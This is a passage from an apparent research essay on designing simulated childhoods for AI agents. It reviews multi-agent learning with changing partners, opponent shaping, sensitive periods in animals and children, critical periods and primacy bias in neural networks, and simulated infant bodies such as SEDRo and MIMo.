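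An agent that learned to cooperate while its partner returned favours would lose reward if it kept cooperating in either of the later stages. It can't see p or q, so it has to notice that cooperating now earns less reward, and the partner may have changed again by the time the agent adapts.

The agent's own learning can also make its partner change. If the agent always cooperates, a partner that is still learning discovers that it can get 0 instead of −1 by defecting. Its p falls, and defection becomes the agent's best reply. Foerster, Chen and colleagues found in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) that pairs of ordinary learners, which treated each other as fixed parts of the world, usually ended up defecting against each other and getting about −2 a round.

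### Learning, replacement and reaction

A partner may change through learning that has nothing to do with the agent. For example, a sister who learns to open food boxes on her own will stop coming for help, however well the agent has treated her. A partner may also change in response to the agent, as when a sister becomes wary because the agent has stolen from her. The experimenter may also replace one partner with another, which makes the agent's world non-stationary even if no partner learns anything.

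Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, formally describe partners' reactions as an active Markov game. After each step, every partner updates its policy using its latest experience. That experience depends partly on the agent's action, so the agent influences its partners' future policies without having direct access to them. Most learning algorithms leave this influence out and assume that partners will keep behaving as they do now.

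Branching can separate reaction from the other two. The experimenter saves the whole simulation, then lets the agent keep stealing in some copies and prevents it in others. If the sister becomes wary only where the stealing continues, she is reacting to it. If she becomes wary in all the copies, she would have changed anyway. Each condition needs several copies, because chance events can also make her wary in one copy and leave her trusting in another.

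### One partner after another

Researchers have studied replacement more than reaction because it is easier to control. An early example uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to infer their own from a few hints. For *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning* (2021), Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues trained more than 100 agents to play Hanabi with copies of themselves. Such agents tend to develop private conventions and often play badly with strangers. The researchers then trained one agent with five others in turn, keeping the weights of those five frozen.

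A learner with no protection against forgetting finished with an average score of 0.39 across the five partners, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores with earlier partners had dropped by an average of 0.60 from their peaks. A version of EWC raised the average score to 0.55 and cut the drop to 0.28. A learner that trained with all five partners at once scored 0.70. A few training updates with each old partner recovered some of the loss, raising the unprotected learner's average to 0.52.

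Changing partners also had a benefit. A learner that replayed stored games during training improved its score with unfamiliar partners from 8.2 to 16.3 out of 25. Its score with copies of itself fell from 23.9 to 20.9, presumably because it had given up some private conventions for more widely understood ones. Training with a single partner at first improved the learner's play with partners it had not yet met, but further training reduced that gain, possibly because the learner was adapting too closely to its current partner, as a child with only one playmate might.

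None of the five partners learned, so none of them changed in response to the agent. Nekoei and colleagues hoped to extend the experiment to partners that learn, but reported from preliminary trials that this was "extremely difficult for current methods".

### Ten billion steps in the kitchen

*MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger benchmark for agents that learn together over a long series of tasks. Most of the tasks come from the video game Overcooked, where agents in a small kitchen put three onions into a pot, wait, plate the soup and deliver it. A program generates new kitchens at three levels of difficulty. In the hardest, walls often separate the agents, so they have to pass ingredients across counters. The agents train for 100 million steps in each kitchen before moving on to the next. They all learn and share one reward. A score of 1 is the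 estimated best that one cook could do alone.

After a series of easy kitchens, learners with no protection against forgetting averaged 0.05 across all of them, having forgotten nearly everything. Ordinary EWC scored 1.00, a version whose old penalties fade over time scored 1.61, and PackNet scored 1.75. PackNet also led in the hardest kitchens, with 1.29.

The ranking of the methods depended on the length of the series. After ten easy kitchens, ordinary EWC and the fading version scored almost the same, at 1.60 and 1.55. After 100 kitchens, ordinary EWC scored 0.23 and the fading version 1.45, because ordinary EWC had accumulated so many penalties that the network could hardly change.

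Agents forgot more when more of them were learning together. In the middle-level kitchens, forgetting rose from 0.06 with two agents to 0.82 with four. Crowding explains some of the difficulty, but each extra learner also makes the world less predictable for the others.

To measure loss of plasticity, Tomilin and colleagues ran unprotected agents through the same ten kitchens ten times, for a total of 10 billion steps. Performance during learning was about 20% lower on average in the repeat rounds than in the first, and the share of inactive units rose from 41% to 51%. They describe this loss of plasticity as notably smaller than earlier single-agent work had found, even though their run was far longer. They conjecture that the difference came from giving each kitchen its own final layer, or output head, which may have kept the corrections for one kitchen from interfering with those for another.

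The conjecture is plausible but untested. The earlier studies used other tasks, networks and measures, so the difference in plasticity could have several causes. Removing the heads cut performance to about a third in the three protected methods that Tomilin and colleagues tried, but that experiment measured overall scores, not the ability to learn. Also, 2,048 kitchens ran in parallel, so each contributed only about five million of the 10 billion steps. Separate heads need a label for the current kitchen. The equivalent in a simulated childhood would be one head per companion, and the agent would have to choose the head by recognising the companion's face, since nobody would supply a label.

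In another experiment, the kitchen stayed the same and the partner changed. One agent cooked with eight partners in turn, for 100 million steps each, and the partners did not learn. Three were trained agents with deliberately incompatible habits, and the others ranged from a human-like planner to a partner that never moved. In the kitchen for which Tomilin and colleagues show full learning curves, every method learned to work with each partner while that partner was there. The unprotected agent lost the skill almost as soon as the next partner arrived, while two methods with fading penalties kept much of it. Separate heads helped those two methods but not the unprotected agent, because training with each new partner overwrote its shared layers. The partners always came in the same order, so the experiment can't show the effect of meeting a particular partner first.

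*MEAL* also measures whether cooks keep their roles. Its index compares how often each agent takes each action, giving 0 if the agents behave identically and 1 if their actions never overlap. In one run on easy kitchens with fading EWC penalties, forgetting was 0.06 measured by soup and 0.28 measured by this index. The team still delivered soup, but the division of labour had changed. In a simulated childhood, total reward could hide a similar change, such as one sibling gradually taking over all the work.

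### Agents that influence what their partners learn

The learners in *MEAL* adapt to their partners without planning for their own effect on those partners. In opponent shaping methods, an agent takes this effect into account and steers what its partner learns. The term covers friendly partners as well as rivals.

The method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, known as LOLA, looks one update ahead. An ordinary learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected return given its own weights θ₁ and its partner's weights θ₂. A LOLA agent tries to raise

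V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change that the partner's next learning step will make. The partner's update depends on how the agent behaves, so the agent has a reason to behave in ways that teach the partner to cooperate. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly arrived at tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. In the formula above, tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, so cooperation pays. Neither agent had a social drive.

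LOLA assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, and *COLA* (2022) points out that this is false when the partner is a LOLA agent too. It also looks only one step ahead. Kim and colleagues instead maximise the average reward over an unlimited future:

ρ = lim (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/T, as T grows without limit

Distant rewards count as much as immediate ones, so the agent aims for a good long-run outcome once its partners have settled. Where they settle can depend on how everyone started. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues assume that agents keep exploring and that the randomness in their learning gradually fades, which under certain conditions makes the outcome independent of the start. That independence is useful for engineers, but a study of childhood should not assume it, because the purpose of the study is to measure how the start affects the outcome.

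Recent work has extended shaping to larger and less artificial settings. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a form of shaping that works with more than two agents, each of which sees only part of the situation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies shaping to language models and finds that partners who begin by defecting need longer encouragement before a shaper can exploit them.

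The experiment most relevant to simulated childhoods is in Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. Their method, DUOS, uses a learned rule to change an agent's policy after each match, based only on the agent's own experience. DUOS played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an ordinary learner for 50 matches of 20 rounds. By the end, the ordinary learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When the team repeated the matches with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the ordinary learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds.

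The ordinary learner became cooperative because its partner changed over time, and the partner's final policy alone could not produce the same result. Raising a young agent with a frozen copy of an adult companion might therefore produce a very different agent from letting the two grow up together. The example comes from a tiny game, and the cooperative learner was also being exploited, which an observer who measured only its generosity would have missed. When DUOS played a copy of itself, both sides cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds.

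Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, changed the mixture of partners instead. Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half of them against another learning agent and half against simple partners with randomly chosen habits. The agents learned to cooperate without being told which kind of partner they had. Agents that were told ended in mutual defection, as did agents that trained only against another learner.

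Weis and colleagues tested each stage of their explanation for the result. Varied partners teach an agent to work out whom it is playing and adapt during the episode, using its memory while its weights stay fixed. Another agent can exploit that flexibility by making cooperation just worthwhile for it while keeping the larger share. When two agents try this on each other, they push each other towards cooperation. The same game and rewards produced cooperators or defectors depending on the mix of partners. An experimenter who tests a sharing drive with only one mix of partners could easily attribute to the drive an effect that the partners caused.

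### Drive, learning or drift?

Suppose an agent leaves its sister 60% of the food at two million steps and 30% at six million. Its drive follows the same fixed rule throughout, though the reward from that rule may have changed as the sister became more familiar. The agent may have learned to be selfish, or the sister may have become harder to live with.

Saved copies can help tell these apart. The experimenter pairs the agent from each age with the sister from each age, with weights frozen and memories intact, and measures how much the agent shares. The figures are invented.

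| | Sister at two million steps | Sister at six million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent at two million steps | 60% | 35% |
| Agent at six million steps | 55% | 30% |

Here the sister accounts for 25 points of the fall and the agent for 5. If these did not add up to the total fall, the sister and the agent would have changed in ways that depended on each other.

Comparing agents with and without the drive has a similar complication, because the partners learn too, so the two groups grow up with different companions. Suppose agents with the drive share 50% and agents without it share 20%. The experimenter could raise a third group without the drive among saved copies of the first group's partners. If that group shares 35%, about half of the drive's effect came through its influence on the partners. The full 30-point difference helps predict what a society of such agents would be like, but the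 half that came from the agent itself better predicts how a single agent would behave among people who grew up without it.

### Fixed, replayed and co-learning partners

A fixed partner has frozen weights but can still respond to what the agent does. A replayed partner is a recording of earlier actions. A co-learning partner updates its weights throughout the run, as the agent does.

| Partner | What the experimenter controls | What the experiment loses |
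|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Every agent meets a partner with the same habits, so lasting changes must come from the agent | The partner's development, and any lasting effect of the agent on its habits |
| Replayed | Every agent sees the same actions at the same steps, including a partner's development | All response to the agent |
| Co-learning | The starting weights and learning rules | Exact repetition, and a simple way to tell whose learning caused a change |

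An agent with frozen weights can still change its behaviour. In one test, Weis and colleagues froze the weights of an agent that had learned to adapt to its partners. A new agent still managed to exploit it, because the frozen agent went on adapting through its memory. A frozen partner like this could stay wary of an agent that had mistreated it until someone cleared its memory, but it could not become permanently more suspicious.

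Nothing the agent does affects a recording's next move, so p and q in the formula for cooperation are always equal. An agent that seeks only the game's rewards therefore never gains by cooperating with a recording. Recordings are a poor model of company, but they are useful for testing a drive. If an agent goes on sharing with a recording, the reason can't be that sharing changes the partner's behaviour. The agent may still be following a habit from earlier company, so the test works best on agents that have only met recordings.

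An experimenter can also save a co-learning partner's network at regular intervals and run the copies in order. The partner then develops on a fixed schedule and responds to the current agent within each stage, but its development does not depend on that agent. This would separate the effects of a partner's growing older from those of its adapting to the agent. The DUOS experiment compared a changing partner with a frozen one, so it does not show whether a scheduled series of policies would have worked as well.

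### Many short acquaintances or one long one

Short episodes with rotating partners can teach an agent a good deal about how to deal with partners in general. The Hanabi learner got better at playing with strangers, and the agents in the mixed pool learned to judge a partner within 100 rounds. Rotation may be all the experiment needs if the drive concerns how an agent treats people it has just met. None of these studies compared rotation with one long relationship, but the prisoner's dilemma gives some idea of where the two would differ.

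Suppose a partner takes no notice of the agent's last move but slowly learns whether to trust it. Each time the agent cooperates, the partner's chance of cooperating rises by 0.0004 in each of the next 2,000 rounds. Cooperating costs the agent 1 point and eventually brings back

2 × 0.0004 × 2,000 = 1.6

In a long relationship, an agent that cares about the distant future should cooperate. If its partner starts with a 10% chance of cooperating, the agent's steady cooperation raises that chance to 90%.

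If the experimenter divides the same life into episodes of 100 rounds, each with a new partner, one cooperative act returns at most 0.08 and the agent learns to defect. Adding some partners who already trust people doesn't change this, because the agent gets the benefits of kindness without having been kind. The episodes would include every stage of a friendship, but the agent would never see its own conduct lead from one stage to the next.

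The rotation works better if the partners keep their weights and memories between episodes and come back. With eight such partners taking turns, the agent still gets its 1.6 points, but over 16,000 rounds instead of 2,000. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the discounted value of that reward is only about 0.8, compared with about 1.45 in a single relationship, and 0.8 is less than what the agent gives up by cooperating. The experimenter would have to raise the discount factor to about 0.99994 for cooperation to be the better choice again, and the learning algorithm would have to carry its expectations across episode boundaries. The agent would then have one continuous life with the same eight partners, even if the program still divided it into episodes.

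## Whether early periods have lasting effects, and how to build them in

In the calculation with eight returning partners, an act of cooperation has the same effect whatever the agent's age. But in animals, an experience that has lifelong effects if it happens in the first weeks may have almost none a few months later. If simulated agents are similar, a test run at the wrong age could fail to detect a social drive.

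Conclusions about early life are often stronger than the study designs support. If animals reared alone grow up disturbed, this shows that deprivation is harmful, but not that its timing matters. Evidence for a sensitive period requires comparing animals that had the same experience or deprivation at different ages. Establishing a critical period also requires showing that later attempts to repair the harm fail.

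### Imprinting, isolation and rescue

Imprinting in birds has a sensitive period. In the 1950s Eckhard Hess let mallard ducklings follow a moving decoy at different ages, and those exposed to it 13 to 16 hours after hatching followed it best. Domestic chicks also imprint most readily in their first days. But the period doesn't end at a fixed age. Chicks kept in darkness can still imprint at an age when chicks reared in the light no longer do, which suggests that forming an attachment helps to end the period.

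A chick's first attachment is not always permanent. In experiments in the 1980s, chicks that had imprinted on a rotating red box shifted their preference after enough time with a stuffed jungle fowl, while chicks that had met the fowl first kept preferring it. In 2012 a Japanese team reported that an injection of thyroid hormone let chicks imprint after the usual period had ended. Imprinting therefore has a sensitive period rather than a critical one.

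Harry Harlow and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin kept infant rhesus monkeys alone in closed chambers from birth for three, six or twelve months, then let them into a playroom with ordinary monkeys. According to their 1965 report, the three-month isolates came out in a state of shock, and one refused to eat and died, but the survivors soon learned to play. The six-month isolates were fearful and hardly played with the others. The twelve-month isolates showed almost no social behaviour. Each group had only a few animals.

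These three groups show that deprivation does harm, but not whether its timing matters, because the monkeys isolated for longer also came out at a later age. Another group was isolated for only the second half of their first year, and they coped far better than monkeys isolated for the first six months. Six months of isolation therefore did more damage early than late, which is evidence for a sensitive period.

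Harlow's laboratory later found that even this damage was largely reparable. Normal monkeys of the same age had attacked the isolates, which made matters worse. In 1972 Stephen Suomi and Harlow instead paired monkeys isolated for six months with normal monkeys only about three months old, which clung to them and did not attack. After about six months together, the isolates behaved almost normally, and a 1975 study had similar success with monkeys isolated for a year. Anyone who had tried only companions of the same age would have concluded that there was a critical period. The same mistake is easy to make in a simulation, so an experimenter should offer a deprived agent several kinds of partner before deciding that it cannot recover.

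### Several windows in one species

Isolating mice after weaning gives a result closer to a critical period. In 2012 Manabu Makinodan and colleagues housed mice alone from weaning at day 21 until day 35, then with other mice for a month. The isolated mice still interacted less with others, did worse on a test of working memory and had thinner insulation around the nerve fibres of the prefrontal cortex. Mice whose isolation began at day 35 did not show these effects. But another laboratory later made adult mice with the same early isolation sociable again by artificially activating particular cells in the prefrontal cortex, so the capacity for social behaviour had evidently survived.

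Gül Dölen's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University studied a different window, in which mice learn to like a place because they have had company there. Each mouse spends a day with its cage-mates on one kind of bedding and a day alone on another, and the experimenters compare its preference before and after. In 2019 the laboratory reported results from more than 300 male mice at 14 ages between 21 and 112 days. The preference for the bedding associated with company peaked at 42 days of age and was gone by 98 days.

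In *Psychedelics reopen the social reward learning critical period* (2023), Nardou, Sawyer and colleagues tried to restore social reward learning in adult male mice. They injected the mice with a psychedelic drug at 96 days old and tested them two days later, in groups of 9 to 18. Mice that received salt water learned no preference, but mice that received psilocybin, LSD, ketamine or ibogaine did. Ketamine's effect was gone within a week, while psilocybin's lasted two weeks, LSD's three and ibogaine's at least four. This order matches how long each drug's immediate effects last in people. The drugs did not change how strongly the mice learned to like a place where they had received cocaine, so they had not simply improved learning in general.

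Dölen's team had already reopened the window with MDMA. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychedelic Drug MDMA May Reawaken 'Critical Period' in Brain*, this worked only if the mice were with other mice when they received the drug.

Nardou and colleagues describe a critical period, but they did not deprive any mice of company in youth. They measured how readily mice learn at each age and tested them soon after the lesson, so the results do not show that a preference learned at 42 days lasts into old age. In the curve they fitted to the 2019 data, age explained only about 11% of the variation between mice. A simulation with five agents at each age could easily miss an effect this weak.

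The window might close because company becomes less rewarding or because the brain learns less from the reward. The study gives some support to the second explanation. In slices of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, the hormone oxytocin weakened certain signals between cells if the mouse had received a psychedelic, but not if it had received salt water or cocaine. The psychedelics had restored these connections' ability to change, without altering the strength of the signals before oxytocin was added. A designer who wanted to copy the mouse would therefore vary how fast the agent learns from company as it ages, and keep its drive for company constant.

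*Maturation of nucleus accumbens synaptic transmission signals a critical period* deals with BTBR mice, an inbred strain used as a model of autism. Most drug treatments that lastingly improved their social behaviour targeted mice no older than three weeks, although very few studies of any treatment looked for lasting effects. So the ages at which treatment has lasting effects, isolation does harm and mice learn best from social reward all differ within one species. An agent with several social drives may need a separate timetable for each.

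### A randomised trial with children

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project provides the strongest human evidence because it randomly chose which children left an institution. Starting in 2001, it enrolled 136 children, aged about 6 to 31 months, who lived in Romanian institutions. It placed half with foster families that it recruited and supported, and left the rest in usual care. At 54 months, the foster children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for children in usual care and 109 for children from the same city who had always lived with their families. At 42 months, about 49% of the foster children were securely attached to their caregiver, compared with 18% of children in usual care and 65% of the family-raised children.

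The random assignment is strong evidence that institutional care caused some of the harm and that living with a family repaired part of it. The evidence for a sensitive period is weaker. Children who moved before about age two tended to do better, but the project did not randomise the age of placement, and children who moved earlier had also spent less time in the institution. Age and length of deprivation are therefore confounded, as they were in Harlow's first three groups. The recovery is evidence against a critical period for attachment, at least among children placed by age two and a half.

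### Windows that nobody designed

Some artificial networks have early sensitive periods that nobody designed. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, imitated a childhood cataract. They trained a network to classify photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, but for the first part of training they shrank each picture to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They then trained the network on clear pictures for 160 more epochs (passes through all the pictures). If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one trained only on clear pictures, and it made up to three times as many errors.

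They also tested timing by blurring the pictures for 40 epochs at a time and varying when the blur began. Sensitivity to the blur peaked at about epoch 30, while the network was improving fastest, and a later blur had little or no effect. An earlier experiment on kittens, with one eye closed for 10 to 12 days at different ages, produced a curve of similar shape.

The kind of disturbance mattered as much as its timing. Turning all the pictures upside down or shuffling the labels had no lasting effect, because the network quickly adapted once normal training resumed. Replacing every picture with random noise did some harm, but less than blurring. Achille and colleagues explain that the network learned nothing about pictures from the noise, but wrongly learned from the blurred pictures that pictures have no fine detail.

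If this carries over to social learning, an agent that learns the wrong meaning for a gesture early on should be able to correct it later, as the network corrected its labels. An agent that never learned to tell faces apart might not recover. A caregiver that moves without responding to the agent could also do more lasting damage than no caregiver, because the agent would learn that companions do not respond. However, the analogy may not be reliable, since total isolation severely damaged Harlow's monkeys.

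Achille and colleagues traced the window to Fisher information, the measure of a weight's importance that elastic weight consolidation uses. Its total across the network rose steeply early in training and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving, and sensitivity to blur followed nearly the same curve. A network trained on blurred pictures came to depend mainly on its top layer. Its reliance shifted back to the middle layers if clear pictures arrived early enough, but not if they arrived later. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found such periods even in networks that have no non-linear units and are simple enough to analyse mathematically. In these networks, the window depended on depth and on the structure of the data.

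Later work has made the damage look less permanent. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment and found the same loss, but most of it disappeared when he returned the learning rate to its starting value at the moment the pictures became clear. In his standard schedule the learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, so a network whose blur ended at epoch 140 started training on clear pictures at about 1.4% of its original learning rate. The falling rate cannot be the whole explanation, because Achille and colleagues had also found a window, though a longer one, with a constant rate. But a large jump in the rate can still undo most of the damage, so these networks, like the chicks, have a sensitive period in the strict vocabulary.

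Pawlak also found that starting a network on clear pictures, but only 2% of them, harmed it more than the heavy distortions did. A young agent with perfect eyesight and a single companion could therefore be worse off than one with blurred vision and varied company. When he distorted the pictures of only some classes, overall accuracy stayed high, but the network often mistook pictures from other classes for members of the distorted ones, and raising the learning rate did less to correct this error. An agent reared among odd examples of one type of partner might likewise earn a normal total reward and still misjudge that type for life.

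Early limits on the senses might even help. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) contrasts these results with a hypothesis from Vogelsang and colleagues that babies' poor eyesight leads the brain to take in large shapes before details. Whether a limit helps or harms may depend on when it ends and what the learner does next.

Reinforcement learners have a related weakness, which Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues named after the human tendency to cling to first impressions (*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). They let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, trained it 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. Almost a million new steps did not repair the damage. In another test, an agent that updated its network nine times per step also performed badly, but a fresh network learned quickly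 from that agent's stored experience, so the experience was good enough and the old network could no longer use it.

Storing experience makes the bias worse because early events stay available for longest. If the agent draws evenly from everything it has stored, the expected number of times it trains on an event from step i, in a life of T steps, is proportional to

ln(T/i)

In a life of a million steps, the agent will train on an event from step 1,000 about ten times as often as on one from step 500,000. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) reports that an agent whose network was re-initialised seven times still overfitted its early data, because old events dominated what it drew from its memory store. A simulated child that replays its memories would therefore have a built-in bias towards its first caregiver, and an experimenter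 might mistake this for imprinting. Replaying old memories less often, a remedy mentioned earlier for loss of plasticity, would weaken this bias.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found the same bias in networks that learn first by prediction or classification and then by reward, as today's language models do. In a controlled experiment, a network first learned to recognise handwritten digits, some of which it saw far more often than others. Reward training then mostly improved its recognition of the digits it already knew. The more uneven the early data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits, and the fewer of its weights changed. Rewarding it mainly for rare digits helped at first, but it then forgot the common ones. A network that started the reward stage with random weights did not lose its range in this way. Pre-training a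 simulated infant on convenient data, so that it doesn't have to learn to see from scratch, may therefore limit which companions it can later learn about.

### Learning and drives that change with age

An experimenter can make an agent's age matter by changing how fast it learns, which rewards it receives, what its body can do, or how much of the world it encounters.

A falling learning rate is the simplest method. The Wood laboratory lowered the rate for the whole network and then froze it, which also ended every other kind of learning. The mice suggest something more local. A designer could multiply the learning rate of only those layers that store attachments by a gate such as

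g(t) = 1/(1 + e^((t − c)/s))

where t is the agent's age in steps, c the age at which the gate is half closed and s the abruptness of the closing. With c at two million steps and s at 200,000, the attachment layers learn at 99% of full speed at one million steps, at half speed at two million and at less than 1% at three million. The rest of the network goes on learning.

Freezing the attachment layers may not preserve an early attachment, because they take their input from layers that recognise faces. If the face layers keep changing, the frozen layers receive altered signals. The designer has to keep a fixed copy of the face features for the attachment layers, or freeze both sets of layers at the same time.

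Imprinting in chicks suggests making the gate, g, depend on experience instead of age. If g equals 1 minus the agent's familiarity score for the partner it knows best, the window closes as the agent gets to know somebody and stays open if the agent is reared alone. Two agents of the same age may then be at different stages, so the experimenter has to record when each agent's window closed.

Alicea, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Embodied Learning Using Developmental Braitenberg Vehicles*, propose a critical period for wiring in simple simulated vehicles whose sensors drive their wheels through a small network. During this period, a search program adds and alters connections at a high rate. Afterwards these changes nearly stop, and learning only adjusts the strengths of the remaining connections. Alicea and colleagues expect an early critical period to produce adults that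 resemble one another, because the wiring settles before the vehicles have had varied experiences. They illustrate the design with made-up data, so this prediction is still untested.

Drives can also follow a timetable, in which the designer multiplies each drive's reward by a weight that depends on age. For example, a drive for approval might have zero weight until the agent can recognise faces. Cannell's plan to gradually replace a selfish drive for empowerment with concern for others is one such timetable.

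Stopping the learning and switching off the drive can look identical in adolescence, since either one stops the agent from forming new attachments, but they should have different effects in adulthood. If only the learning stops, old attachments last. If the drive is switched off while learning continues, nothing rewards the agent for seeking out its old companion, and the attachment should fade, much as a curious agent would lose interest in a companion it had learned to predict.

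### Reward schedules found by evolution

*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) tested timetables for drives directly. It shows how hard it is to get a timetable right, though none of the drives was social and no agent had a companion.

The agents lived in small grid worlds. In the first task, DoorKey, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a marked square. In KeyCorridor it had to open a door, fetch a key, unlock another door and pick up a ball. The layout changed with every episode. The reward at each step was

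r = r_task + 0.003 × [α(t) × agency + β(t) × novelty + γ(t) × reactivity]

where γ(t) is a weight and not the discount factor. The task reward was paid only on success, and more for a quicker success. Agency paid 1 whenever the agent's action changed its position, its direction or what it was carrying, in imitation of a newborn's discovery that its movements have effects. Novelty paid 1/√N for a situation that the agent had met N times, so the hundredth visit earned a tenth as much as the first. Reactivity rose from 0 to 1 as the agent approached the goal, and represented the adolescent's pull towards immediate reward.

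Each weight was set at five evenly spaced points in training and changed linearly between them, so fifteen numbers described a schedule. Four evolutionary algorithms searched for good schedules. Each began with 12 candidates, trained an agent from scratch under every one, and used the agents' scores on the task to propose new candidates, for 15 generations. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then used the best schedule from each search to train ten agents with different random starting points. The table gives their average scores.

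| Schedule | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved by L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Evolved by DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Evolved by CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Evolved by xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Agency, then novelty, then reactivity | 0 | 0 |
| Reactivity, then novelty, then agency | 0 | 0.628 |
| All three drives equal throughout | 0 | 0 |

All the evolved schedules made novelty the strongest drive at the start. None recovered the biological order, in which agency comes first, and agents given a hand-designed schedule with that order could not solve either task.

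The advantage of the evolved schedules is small. On DoorKey, the best one beat the task reward alone by 0.076, about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba reports no significance tests because ten agents per condition might be too few. The search itself had used one of the ten random starting points. On KeyCorridor, the search never improved on the best schedules from its first random batch, so evolution added nothing to random sampling there. Two of those schedules failed completely with seven of the ten starting points.

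The failure of the biological order is also hard to interpret. The search could choose the strength of the drives as well as their order, but the strengths in the hand-made schedules were not tuned. On KeyCorridor, the two more reliable evolved schedules gave the drives low weights. The order from agency to reactivity may be a poor one, or the drives may have been too strong for any order to work. Agency and reactivity also give reward at every step, and reaching the goal ends that reward, which may have taught some agents not to finish. Tuning the drive strengths in each hand-made schedule would separate these explanations.

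The lesson for social drives is that a biologically realistic timetable can make an agent worse than one with no added drives. A researcher who copied a child's timetable into a simulation and got a poor result might blame the drive when the problem was its timing or strength. Searching for the best timetable carries a different risk. Grid-world tasks have a score that is independent of the drives, but tests of social drives don't, so a researcher who tries 180 timetables and keeps the one that produces the kindest agent has chosen the result.

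### Bodies and senses that grow

A baby's own limits divide much of its development into stages. It cannot see across the room or crawl away, so for some months it mostly experiences whoever is holding it. Two simulation projects copy these limits.

*SEDRo* (Pothula, Mondol and colleagues, 2020), from the University of Texas at Arlington, covers the time from before birth to 12 months in four stages. The fetus floats in a dark space and has no vision. After birth the agent is near-sighted and too weak to move about, then it crawls, and finally it walks. The world stays the same after birth, but the agent's muscles get stronger and its vision gets sharper. The agent has 2,110 touch sensors, concentrated on the face, lips and hands, and each eye combines a sharp central view with a blurred wide one. The program runs 100 steps per second of simulated time.

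SEDRo is useful for studying innate drives because its environment gives no rewards. It gives the agent readings such as how full its stomach is, and the agent's own rules turn these into rewards or penalties. An experimenter can therefore change the drives without changing the body or the house.

In *Modeling Social Interaction for Baby in Simulated Environment for Developmental Robotics* (2020), Mondol, Pothula and Park describe a simulated mother who feeds the baby at set times and whenever it cries, which it has to do when its stomach runs low. She holds up toys and names them, and at later stages she names whatever the baby touches. Because sound was not yet available, her speech reaches the baby one letter at a time. The designers write scenes based on infant research and record actors performing them, and the program plays a scene on schedule or in response to something the baby does.

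Such a mother can teach an agent that crying brings food, but she can't teach it that biting makes her act coldly unless somebody has written that scene. Pothula and colleagues call the lack of real back-and-forth a major limitation. They stop at 12 months partly because conversation before that age runs mostly one way. They also note that infants can learn from a live language tutor but not from a video of the same lesson, which counts against Byrnes's idea of a childhood spent largely watching recordings, at least for the first year.

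SEDRo measures age by ability as well as time. Its planned tests come from experiments on real infants. In one, a rod moves behind a box so that only its ends show. Babies under three months respond as if they saw two rods, and babies past four months as if they saw one. If an agent fails a test for its stage, researchers can replay the relevant experiences before moving on. This avoids the arbitrary conversion of steps to days that was a problem in the comparison with zebrafish. But slow learners then get more childhood experience than fast ones, and an experimenter comparing drives would have to record the difference. Both papers present work in progress, and neither reports an agent that has grown up in SEDRo.

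MIMo, a simulated infant from a group based in Frankfurt, has a more carefully measured body. The version of López, Lenz and colleagues (2025), in *MIMo grows! Simulating body and sensory development in a multimodal infant model*, can take any age from birth to 24 months. They fitted each body measurement to a curve

f(x) = a × log(x + b) + c

where x is the age in months and a, b and c come from data on real children. Weight and muscle strength grow in proportion to the volume of each body part, and the resulting height and head size stay within the normal range for infants worldwide.

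The simulation filters the infant's vision and lets through finer detail as the infant ages. A pattern of f stripes per degree of view keeps a share 1 − f/a of its contrast, where a is here the number of stripes per degree in the finest pattern an infant of that age can see. Finer patterns vanish. If a is 2, a pattern of one stripe per degree loses half its contrast. The simulation can also delay signals to and from the brain. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the infant still learned to touch a target, but it took longer and its hand wavered. Simulated infants could lift their head and leg at a younger age than real ones. López and colleagues note that the comparison is not rigorous, since the program switched the muscles on at full strength and the infant had nothing to learn.

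MIMo's body cannot yet grow during a simulation. The original paper, *MIMo* (2023), suggested training a skill while the body slowly changes, but in the new version the experimenter sets the age at the start of an experiment. To simulate a continuous childhood, the experimenter would have to stop the simulation periodically, build a slightly larger body and continue with the same network weights. Each change of body would reset the world unless the program also restored the toys and the positions and memories of everyone in the room. Many small changes should disturb the learner less than a few large ones, if the evidence on gradually changing worlds applies to bodies.

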